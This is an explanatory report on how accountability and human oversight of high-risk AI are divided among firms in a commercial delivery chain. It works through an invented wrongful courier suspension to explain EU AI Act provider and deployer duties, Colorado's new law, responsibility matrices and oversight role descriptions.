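# Accountability roles and human intervention points for high-risk AI in commercial delivery chains

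## What accountability and human oversight mean in a delivery chain

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare many of the routine decisions in getting a product or service to a customer, such as which supplier to order from, which driver takes which job, and which order to cancel. Each decision usually depends on several firms. A delivery chain is all the firms that bring the product or service to the customer, including those that supply the AI. Accountability in such a chain concerns who has to answer for a decision that went wrong, while human oversight concerns who can stop or change the decision, and when. Both are hard to settle because the firm that notices the harm is often not the firm whose software caused it, and it may have no authority to correct the problem.

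### One wrongful suspension

In an invented chain of four companies, an online retailer sells household goods and hires a carrier to deliver them. The carrier manages self-employed couriers through a system it bought from a software vendor. The system assigns jobs, cancels deliveries that nobody can make in time, and suspends couriers' accounts. It reads free text, such as customers' complaints, using a general-purpose model, which is built for many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The vendor rents this model from the fourth company, the model supplier.

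On a Monday evening, a customer complains that a parcel marked as delivered is missing, and that the same thing happened last month. The courier had left the parcel with a neighbour, as the customer had instructed, and photographed it. The vendor's software sends the complaint to the model for classification without the photograph, and the model labels it "probable theft by courier". The courier's record already has one such label from the month before, and the second lowers the courier's reliability score below the vendor's threshold for suspension.

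The vendor's product has a setting that holds every suspension until a person at the carrier confirms it. The carrier switched this off during a busy season and never switched it back on. At 7.10 on Tuesday the system locks the account and returns the day's 34 parcels to the pool. It finds other couriers for 29 of them and cancels the other five, including a heater for one of the retailer's customers. The retailer sees only the status "cancelled, no courier available".

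| Firm | What its staff could see on Tuesday morning | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | At most the complaint and the label | The model, for all customers at once |
| Vendor | The label, the score and the rule that applied | The rule, the threshold, the default settings |
| Carrier | The suspension, the courier's history, the photograph | The account, the route, the confirmation setting |
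| Retailer | A cancelled delivery | A refund or a second shipment |

The courier had the best evidence but could not change anything. Only the carrier could have repaired the damage that morning, and its staff had no particular reason to look.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which helps locate the fault. The theft label was a prediction about one parcel. The low score amounted to a recommendation, the rule turned it into a decision, and the locked account was the execution. With the confirmation setting off, no one had to confirm the recommendation before it became a decision, so no person at any of the four firms decided to suspend this courier. The last human choice that mattered was to leave the setting off, and whoever made it had no particular courier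 in mind.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday speech treats these words as near-synonyms, but in the courier's case they come apart.

- **Responsibility** for a task is the duty to carry out a given piece of work. The vendor's engineers are responsible for keeping the suspension threshold at a sensible level.
- **Accountability** is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences if the explanation fails. The carrier's head of operations has to tell the courier why the account is locked, and may lose the post if the only answer is that the software did it.
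- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for damage. If a court orders the carrier to pay for the courier's lost earnings, the carrier is liable.

The firm accountable for a delivery need not be the one that performs the tasks involved. A retailer may owe its customer a refund even if its staff performed none of the tasks that failed. A firm can hand a task to software but not accountability for it, because software has no job or contract to lose. A firm can transfer accountability to a subcontractor only if the person entitled to an explanation is willing to accept it from the subcontractor.

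### Where the person stands

An intervention point is a predefined place in a process where a named role may or must approve, change, halt or reverse an automated decision. An override occurs when a person replaces the system's decision with another, as would have happened if someone at the carrier had looked at the photograph and reopened the account. People can hold three positions relative to a system, and these take very different amounts of time. Suppose the carrier's system makes 40,000 job assignments and 60 suspensions in a twelve-hour day.

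With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision before it takes effect. At ten minutes per case, checking the suspensions takes ten hours a day, a little more than one full-time job. Checking the assignments at thirty seconds each would take 333 hours a day, or more than forty people on eight-hour shifts, and would delay every parcel until someone had checked its assignment.

A human on the loop monitors the running system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Decisions take effect at once, and one supervisor per shift may be enough. The drawback is that a fault does harm until somebody notices it. If a faulty update triples the rate of suspensions and the supervisor takes four hours to notice, about forty couriers will have lost their morning's work for no reason. A single wrongful suspension, like the one on Tuesday, would probably not look unusual on the supervisor's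 screen.

A human in command decides whether, when and for what purposes the company uses the system. This adds no delay to individual decisions, but it takes days or weeks of assessment before launch and at each review. Letting the software assign jobs but not suspend anyone would have prevented this courier's suspension, and a director at the carrier could have set that limit. Having a director in command would not have protected the courier if that director had allowed the software to suspend people.

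Most companies will want to combine types of human oversight. The carrier, for example, could put a person in the loop for suspensions and on the loop for assignments, with a director in command of both.

### What "high-risk" means in EU law

The law requires human oversight mainly for high-risk systems, which the EU defines in its AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are lawful but carry strict duties. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its professional work.

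The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed account of which systems count as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires a check by an outside body. Or its provider may intend it for one of the uses that the Act lists under eight areas, such as education, law enforcement and employment. The list is exhaustive and does not include planning van routes or reordering stock, so software for those jobs is usually not high-risk, however much money depends on it.

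The courier system falls under the employment area, which covers self-employed people who find work through a platform as well as employees. In this area, the European Commission distinguishes ways of assigning work by what they depend on. Assigning a job to whoever is nearest should generally not count as high-risk. Withholding delivery slots from workers who accept fewer jobs or respond more slowly does count, because the allocation then depends on their behaviour. Tracking parcels and alerting the employee in charge to a wrong turn is not high-risk, provided the company doesn't also use the data to assess performance. Nor is a tool that tells couriers where demand will be high, if they can ignore it without penalty.

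The list also includes ending a work relationship, which the European Commission judges more by its effects than by what it is called. In one of the Commission's examples, a tutoring platform suspends a self-employed teacher for a month when a performance score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and closes the account permanently if the low ratings persist. The draft treats this as termination in substance. Long or frequent suspensions may have the same effect as a final one. It is less clear whether the loss of a single day would, but this hardly affects the vendor, because classification depends on the system's purpose rather than the length of any one suspension. A system meant to score couriers' conduct is on the list because of that purpose alone.

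The vendor might try several ways out, and the draft closes most of them:

- It could write into its terms of service that customers must not use the product for employment decisions. This fails if its brochures advertise automatic suspension, because the intended purpose is read from all the provider's materials together.
- It could split the product into a scoring module, a rules module and a module that locks accounts. Regulators would assess linked parts as one system where their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.
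- It could say that the product only prevents theft. The draft does exempt systems that serve "purely and exclusively" to protect property, but a system that also hands out work according to a reliability score doesn't fit that description.
- It could invoke the Act's exemption for listed uses without significant risk, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. That exemption is closed to any system that profiles people, and a reliability score built from a courier's record almost certainly does.

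The European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The role people play can help show that the system's own task is only preparatory, but a provider can't move a product into a lower class just by requiring a person to sign off. A decision still counts as the system's if the person who formally takes it relies significantly on the system's output. One example in the Commission's draft is a ride-hailing platform that formally has human oversight, but where appeals rarely change a driver's pay. Human oversight is therefore one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that provides it must still meet the others.

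All this rests on draft guidelines. The European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. No final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a report on the November session of a body that brings member states together on the Act, does not mention one. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, says the Commission has promised to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026, whereas SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, reports no formal timetable. The commentary still gives the original June deadline for comments, so its information may be older.

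Even a final version of the guidelines would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In the law firm Skadden's client note *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still expect the guidelines to influence how regulators read and enforce the Act. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

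### Costly decisions that the law leaves alone

The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but a firm can make ruinous decisions without affecting any of them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of private individuals but not of companies. It also generally excludes systems that compare suppliers' tenders, provided they evaluate the offers and not a self-employed person behind one of them. Businesses make these decisions routinely, and a bad one can stop deliveries for weeks.

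Companies therefore set risk tiers of their own. The retailer in the example might use its top tier for any automated decision that can cost more than €50,000 or that nobody can undo within a day. Its stock-ordering software would then get a human check that the AI Act does not require, while the carrier's suspensions, which cost the retailer one heater, might not reach the top tier. The legal tiers are based on harm to people, whereas the company's are based mostly on harm to the company. Some buyers apply the legal standard anyway. The European Commission observes, in writing about critical infrastructure, that firms may buy systems built to high-risk requirements for reasons of operations, security, governance or liability, whether or not the law obliges them to.

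### Why the firms settle roles beforehand

By Tuesday noon each of the four firms has a defence. The model supplier says it offers a tool for sorting text and never proposed that anyone should lose work over a label. The vendor says it built a confirmation step, which the carrier switched off. The carrier's managers reply that the product should not have let them do so without a warning. The retailer says it hired a carrier so that it would not have to manage couriers. All of these statements are true, so the argument can go on for a long time, and each firm has a financial reason to prolong it. The firms can avoid this dispute by agreeing who is accountable before any failure, when none of them knows whose mistake the agreement will have to cover.

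Human oversight also depends on having time to act. Between 7.10 and the vans' departure, somebody could have saved the route if they had permission to reopen an account, a login that allowed it, and a way to reach the courier. If the dispatcher must first ask a manager, who must ask the vendor, whose support desk opens at nine, the parcels will leave before anyone has established who may decide. Agreeing on roles in advance has limits, since no list foresees every fault and a wrong allocation may be harder to correct once the firms have signed it. But giving the dispatcher clear authority over familiar problems leaves more time to deal with unexpected ones.

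The EU already asks some model makers to do this internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the code, providers must define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause): oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, computing power and access to information. The dispatcher without a login shows why this last requirement is sensible. But the code works inside a single company, whose management can assign and fund these roles. Nobody manages all four firms in the courier's chain, so an allocation among them has to come from the law or from contracts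 between them.

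## The roles that law assigns to suppliers and users

The EU AI Act divides some responsibilities between firms by assigning duties to roles. A firm takes on a role based on what it does with an AI system. For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider and the deployer.

The Act's other roles include importer, distributor and product manufacturer. An importer is a firm in the EU that brings to market a system bearing the name of a provider from outside the EU. A distributor is any other firm in the supply chain that makes the system available in the EU, such as a reseller. Both mainly have to check that the provider has done its work before they pass the system on. The product manufacturer role applies when AI is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates. For example, if a lift maker sells a lift under its own name with AI that stops the doors closing on people,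 it counts as the provider of that AI, even if a specialist firm wrote it (European Commission, *Article 25*, online edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026).

| Firm | Role for the courier system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Provider of a general-purpose model, but not of the courier system | It supplies a part that the vendor builds in |
| Vendor | Provider | It developed the system and sells it under its own name |
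| Carrier | Deployer | It uses the system to manage its couriers |
| Retailer | None | It buys deliveries and never uses the system |

If the vendor is an EU company that sells directly, nobody in the example is an importer or a distributor. If the carrier gave the retailer a login, and the retailer's staff used the reliability scores to keep certain couriers away from its parcels, the retailer would become a deployer too, because it would be "using an AI system under its authority", as the German technology association VDE quotes the Act.

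### Who builds the oversight and who staffs it

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* allows two ways of doing this, which a provider may combine. It can build a safeguard into the system, such as a screen that holds each suspension until somebody confirms it. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained dispatcher check suspensions before the vans leave. The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

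- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For the courier system, a safe state might mean that accounts stay open and couriers keep their current routes. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

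The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data under its control is relevant. It may decide how to organise its staff for this, but a dispatcher who can't reopen an account without phoning a manager lacks the authority Article 26 requires, however well trained.

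The confirmation setting was off on the Tuesday of the wrongful suspension, and who is to blame for that depends largely on the vendor's instructions. If the vendor told customers to keep the setting on, the carrier broke its duty to follow the instructions. If the vendor presented it as optional, the carrier can say it used the product as sold, and attention turns to the vendor's design. Customer misuse alone is not a sufficient defense for the vendor, because Article 14 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is highly foreseeable that a busy carrier would switch off a step that slows it down.

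Even with the setting on, the courier might have been suspended. The vendor's screen would have shown somebody at the carrier a theft label and a low score, but no photograph. That person could have overridden the suspension but would have had little reason to. Without the photograph needed to judge the label, the screen hardly helps anyone interpret it correctly, so the vendor would probably have to redesign the screen.

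Article 26 also covers what the carrier must tell its couriers. Deployers who are employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but this duty may not help people who are self-employed. A separate duty, which includes the self-employed, requires deployers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses to inform any person about whom the system makes, or helps to make, decisions.

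Most of these are duties to take care. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that under Article 26 a firm using AI guarantees that it has monitoring in place, not that nobody will be harmed. The paper treats the duty to suspend a risky system as the exception, because it is absolute. That duty applies only when the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. If the carrier's staff found that dozens of theft labels rested on complaints without photographs, they would have to stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. If the only problem were that the carrier had ignored the instructions, the remedy would be to follow them.

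### How the carrier could become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases. The carrier could bring about two of them without changing the software.

If the carrier relaunches the vendor's app under its own name and rents it to smaller carriers, it becomes the provider, even if the code stays the same, because it has put its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The provision allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the vendor could agree to keep doing the technical work. The provision doesn't specify how prominent the name must be, but a small emblem on the login screen beside the vendor's name probably doesn't present the system as the carrier's own.

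The carrier could become the provider by making a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk. Under the Act, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check, before sale, that the system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Hiring a contractor to retrain the reliability score on the carrier's own delivery records and on footage from cameras in the vans would probably qualify. Switching off the confirmation step is harder to classify. If the vendor offered that option and assessed the product with the step on and off, the change was planned and the carrier remains a deployer. If the vendor had locked the step and the carrier's engineers wrote a script to click "confirm" automatically, the carrier bypassed an oversight measure that the assessment relied on and may well have become the provider.

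A carrier could also change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. Software that plans van routes usually falls outside the list of high-risk uses. If the carrier starts using the software's record of how long each courier takes at each door to decide whose contract to renew, the planning tool becomes a tool for evaluating workers. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), Schnurr (2026) thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely count as changing its purpose. A firm could do this by accident if a manager pastes a month of complaints into an office chatbot and asks which couriers to drop.

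In each case the carrier takes on the provider's obligations, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment, even though it may never have seen how the software works. The original provider is legally no longer the provider of that specific system.

### What the original provider must hand over

A carrier can't document software that somebody else wrote, so Article 25 obliges the original provider to cooperate closely, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, specify what this includes where relevant. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether it meets its obligations. It must disclose known limitations and failure modes, for instance that the theft label is unreliable when a complaint arrives without a delivery photograph.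 It must also give targeted technical access for testing and validation, perhaps through a test account in which the carrier can run last year's complaints.

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception does little for the vendor, whose product is high-risk from the start, but far more for the company behind the route planner or the office chatbot, which can add one sentence to its terms. A carrier that ignores the sentence takes on all of a provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. For firms that read the terms, this is in practice a ban on such uses. Even where the duty applies, it does not override trade secrets and intellectual property, and disputes over how much a supplier may withhold on those grounds will probably be frequent.

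These duties do not apply yet. According to the annotated texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26*, they will apply to both providers and deployers from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. The vendor therefore has about a year to redesign its confirmation screen.

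### How little each firm sees of the chain

Roles like these suit a chain in which one firm built the product and another uses it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that chains built on rented AI services often look different. Several firms each control their own component, the set of firms can change from one use to the next, and typically nobody controls the whole chain. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along the chain. A firm generally knows the firms it deals with, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but may know nothing of those further along. The retailer in the example knows the carrier and may have heard of the vendor. The model supplier knows the vendor as one of thousands of accounts and does not know that couriers are involved.

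Assessing a risk takes knowledge of how a system was made and how people use it, and often no single firm has both. Cobbe and colleagues applied this point to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Under that draft, a customer that put an AI service to a new, high-risk use would have become responsible for how the developer had trained and tested it, while the developer would have had no obligations. The researchers predicted that some customers, unable to comply, would pretend to.

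The final Act and its amendments address part of this criticism, because the developer now has to hand over documents and provide access. The criticism still holds when the developer has ruled out high-risk use, because the duties then fall on the firm least able to perform them, which is what Cobbe and colleagues objected to. The developer may have good reasons for ruling it out, and a customer that was told not to use the system that way has less to complain about than one that was merely left uninformed.

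The courier chain is also unusually tidy, since the vendor rents the model directly from its maker. Schnurr describes three more tangled chains, all of them deliberately simplified, and the vendor could end up in any of them:

- It might buy a complaint-reading tool from another software company, which in turn uses the model. The vendor would then depend on a model supplier with which it has no dealings.
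- It might reach the model through a cloud company, adapt it with complaint records from a data broker, and connect it to an address database that changes every day. The vendor might then count as the provider of the adapted model. An assessment made in March could be out of date by June.
- It might use several AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal in steps and call on other software as they go. One reads the complaint, one checks the courier's location, and one queries a mapping website to work out whether the courier could have been at the door. The connection to the website exists only while the system runs, so the website's owner may never learn that somebody's work depended on the answer.

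In the last of these chains, the vendor would struggle to list its suppliers, let alone reach the written agreement that the Act requires with each of them. Schnurr proposes that each firm request information from its own supplier under existing contracts, and that duties fall only on suppliers that deal directly with the provider about the high-risk system. This is workable, and it spares the mapping website from rules written for high-risk AI. But it also turns the accountability horizon into a legal boundary, because a firm two steps away would owe the vendor nothing directly, however much its component shaped the decision. Large suppliers would gain from a narrow duty, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, though they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

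Reed and colleagues worry more about which firms know what than about how many firms there are. A model's developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what anyone will use it for. The firm using the finished system knows the use but may be unaware of those failures. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge doesn't reach the user: suppliers keep it confidential, suppliers don't know they have created a risk, or the risk comes from the combination of parts and appears only in use.

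The courier's case shows how companies' choices can combine to cause harm without anyone being obviously at fault. Suppose the model supplier tuned its model to flag any suspicious complaint, assuming a person would read it afterwards, and the vendor set its threshold at two labels, assuming labels were rare and reliable. Either choice is defensible, but together they could lead to honest couriers being suspended. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give information to the firms that build on them, but Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic and cannot reflect the risks of a particular use. They conclude that a firm using AI can end up liable for risks it can neither understand nor control.

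### One firm to answer the courier

Reed and colleagues still want the firm that uses the AI to remain the main responsible party, because it governs the setting in which the system acts, even though it may not control every action. This is also more practical for the suspended courier, who knows one firm, the carrier, and can write to it. If responsibility were divided according to each firm's contribution, the courier would first have to discover that a vendor and a model supplier existed, then work out which of them had caused what, without access to either's software.

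A single responsible party also finds it harder to blame the machine. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, insisting that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. But in their account, no outside supplier shared the blame, so the case is only a partial guide to a chain of four firms.

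The Act's two main roles work fairly well in the courier's chain. The vendor is responsible for the screen without the photograph and can fix it for every carrier at once, while the carrier is responsible for the missing reviewer and can appoint one the same day. The courier can complain to the carrier without knowing how the Act divides these responsibilities. The objection has more force in the case of the repurposed chatbot and in the chain with several agents, where the vendor must answer for components it can hardly list.

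The roles also do not account for pressure from customers. If the retailer fined the carrier for every late parcel in December, and the carrier switched off the confirmation step to avoid the fines, the retailer would have helped to cause the suspension without having a role under the Act. A rule that assigned responsibility by each firm's contribution to the risk could cover the retailer, but deciding how much it had contributed would take a long argument.

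The law can keep one firm answerable to the courier and still place duties on the firms that supply it. Reed and colleagues point to British financial regulation, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must assess itself every year and take part in incident exercises, while the banks remain responsible for how they use its services. Reed and colleagues expect major model suppliers to become candidates for designation. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to use what they learn, that foreign governments may object, and that a supplier could face rules that conflict from one country to another. The regime is meant for threats to the whole financial system, so it would not extend to the vendor of a courier app.

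### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado divides duties between developers and deployers. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a law on automated decisions to replace a 2024 act on high-risk AI that the state never implemented. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's note from May. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) gives the same date in *A view from DC*, a column of 20 November for the privacy association IAPP. The attorney general's rules were in interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

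The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, lending and housing. Developers must give deployers a statement of the technology's intended uses and known harmful uses, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also notify deployers of updates likely to affect results, including changes to default settings.

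Colorado differs most from the EU in the role it gives human review. The AI Act requires providers to design for human oversight before sale and deployers to staff it while the system runs. In Colorado, a person can request human review after an adverse decision, and the deployer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. A reviewer who met these requirements would have opened the delivery photograph, but only after the courier had lost a day's work because of the suspension.

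Colorado also takes more account of what suppliers know. A component's maker is not a developer if the component was built into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. That would spare the mapping website, but it gives suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are doing. As under the AI Act, a firm that changes a system's use can become a developer, but not if it keeps the system for internal purposes. The original developer no longer counts as one once an unaffiliated firm has changed the intended use, so a carrier that repurposed a tool for itself could apparently leave the tool with no developer. Unlike EU law, the bill imposes no duty to hand over documentation to whoever changed the system.

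The courier in the example would probably not get a review in Colorado, because the state's law covers work only where it creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. The carrier's couriers are self-employed.

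## Named people and decision rights inside one company

The AI Act places its oversight duties on the carrier, but an employee has to look at the delivery photographs. Until a manager assigns that task to someone, every employee can reasonably assume that a colleague is responsible for it.

Turning the duty into a job takes several steps. The board puts a director in charge of the system, and the director makes the head of operations answerable for suspensions. The head of operations adds checking suspensions to the dispatchers' job description, and then has to put a dispatcher on the rota for it, with a login and enough time to do the checks. The earlier steps are only paperwork, but the rota costs wages, so a company short of money is likely to stop before that step.

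The voluntary framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and for people who are "empowered, responsible, and trained" (quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, 2025). An organisation chart covers the documentation but doesn't give anyone power or training.

*Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the people who should help explain a decision made with AI. A product manager looks after the system from purchase to retirement, and a development team builds and tests it. An "implementer" weighs its output against other evidence and decides. A compliance team and senior management should get assurances from the product manager that the company can explain the system's decisions.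 In a small company, one person may fill several of these posts. A company that buys a system often has no development team of its own and relies on the supplier's, but it keeps the main responsibility for being able to explain the system.

At the carrier, the dispatcher is the implementer, and the development team works for the vendor. The carrier probably has no product manager, because it doesn't think it has a product. But when the busy season ended, a product manager would have asked whether the confirmation setting was back on. The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in UK data law, so the list of roles may change.

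### Who answers for four decisions

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows, for each decision, who does the work, who answers for it, whom they consult beforehand and whom they inform afterwards. Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The carrier's might look like this:

| Decision | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
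|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or reject one suspension | Dispatcher | Head of operations | The courier | The courier; the retailer, if parcels will be late |
| Halt all automatic suspensions | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Nobody | Head of operations, compliance officer, vendor |
| Switch the confirmation setting off or on | System administrator | Head of operations | Compliance officer, vendor | Dispatchers, shift supervisors |
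| Use the scores for a new purpose, such as renewing contracts | Compliance officer, who assesses the change | Director | Head of operations, vendor, couriers' representatives | Dispatchers, all couriers |

The shift supervisor can halt suspensions without consulting anyone, because there is little time before the vans leave. A mistaken halt also does little harm, since it only lets a few couriers who deserved suspension work for another morning. Switching off the confirmation setting is seldom urgent and can do harm for months, so the head of operations has time to hear objections before deciding.

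On the Tuesday of the wrongful suspension, the row for the confirmation setting was missing an entry. Somebody had switched the setting off, but nobody was accountable for when it was switched back on. Naming two people might not have helped much. If the head of operations and the compliance officer were both accountable for the setting, each could take the other's silence for approval. If they disagreed, neither could make the final decision, and a courier who asked for an explanation might be passed back and forth between them.

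Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Keeping an Eye on AI* while working through the example of an AI system for hiring. When they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they noticed that the system had two formally designated overseers, so responsibility could get lost between them. They noticed this before anyone was harmed, which is a fair argument for writing down roles and thresholds.

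A company can have one answerable role and still ask for a second opinion. As with biometric matches under the AI Act, the carrier could ask two dispatchers to separately review any suspension longer than a week. Both dispatchers would do the review, but the head of operations would still answer for whether it happens and whether the two judge independently when they share a desk and a deadline.

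A person can answer for a decision without making it personally. The head of operations can't look at each of the 60 suspensions a day, but must know how many the dispatchers reject, read a sample of the cases, and notice when the numbers look odd. A head of operations who does none of this can sign a letter to the courier but can't explain the decision.

### What a usable role description contains

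The matrix shows that the dispatcher confirms or rejects suspensions, but not how the dispatcher learns of one or what happens if the dispatcher is away. The carrier needs a role description with at least six entries to cover this.

| Entry | For the dispatcher | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system proposes a suspension | The dispatcher first hears of it when the courier phones, after the parcels have gone |
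| Power to halt or reverse | May reject a suspension or reopen an account without asking anyone | The dispatcher sees the mistake and spends the morning looking for a manager |
| Information supplied | The complaint, the delivery photograph, the customer's instructions, the courier's history | The dispatcher sees a theft label and a low score, and confirms |
| Time allowed | Ten minutes per case; the account stays open until someone decides | Cases pile up, and somebody switches off the confirmation step to clear them |
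| Deputy | A second dispatcher on the same shift, with a separate login | On a sick day, suspensions either wait unread or go through unread |
| Next person up | The shift supervisor, for doubtful cases and repeated faults | The dispatcher corrects the same fault twenty times and the vendor never hears of it |

The time allowed is the easiest entry to get wrong. One dispatcher at a time could just manage if suspensions came up evenly through the day, but customers tend to complain in the evening. If 20 of the 60 suspensions come up between seven and eight in the morning, they create 200 minutes of work in that hour, more than three people can finish. The carrier therefore has to decide in advance what the system does with cases nobody has reached. If the account stays open, a backlog lets a few dishonest couriers keep working for a while. If the system locks the account after ten minutes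 without an answer, every backlog leads to a batch of automatic suspensions when the dispatchers are busiest.

The deputy also needs a login, because companies often tie permissions to a person's account. Otherwise, the deputy may not discover the missing access until the first morning working alone.

A role description can't supply everything an overseer needs. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can notice a problem only by having the right information, detecting the relevant signs in it and interpreting them correctly. To act on the problem, the overseer needs authority, skill, an accurate picture of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and willingness. The intervention must also be available, and its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks at that moment. The carrier can write authority and access to information into the job and teach some of the skill, but willingness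 depends more on how the carrier treats its dispatchers. If it measures them by cases cleared per hour, they have a reason to click "confirm", which takes a second, without opening the photograph, which takes several minutes. Gaube and colleagues mention that productivity targets of this kind, which reward staff for quickly accepting a system's output, undermine oversight.

### Dividing the work by independence or by distance

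The dispatcher is responsible for individual cases. Someone also has to oversee the dispatchers, the software and the managers, and at least two detailed schemes exist for dividing that oversight.

One comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, with its four responsibilities for systemic risk. The code's text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, suggests who should hold each of them:

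- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to an independent council. It supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage it and hand parts of the job to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and checks on them.
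- **Assurance** goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseeing body on whether the arrangements are adequate. Outside auditors help where appropriate.

Smaller companies may give oversight to a single board member. This exact allocation is optional under the code, but a company that follows it in a way that suits its risks is presumed to have met the requirement.

The executive who monitors must not also be responsible for the core business activities that produce the risk. A head of product who has promised a launch date is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. The code still leaves ownership of the risk with the head of product, who can change the product, but adds someone else to check. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, came to a similar view after talking to practitioners about risks such as technology failures and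 misconduct. It recommends that the decision-makers closest to where a risk arises own it and that separate experts challenge them. A drawback is that the separate expert usually knows less about the product than the people who built it and can be persuaded to drop objections.

In its October 2026 report on the code, the European Commission concentrates on this allocation because it thinks clarification is most needed there. It compares the requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a detailed checklist. The checklist came rather late, because the EU's AI Office had gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August and had sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

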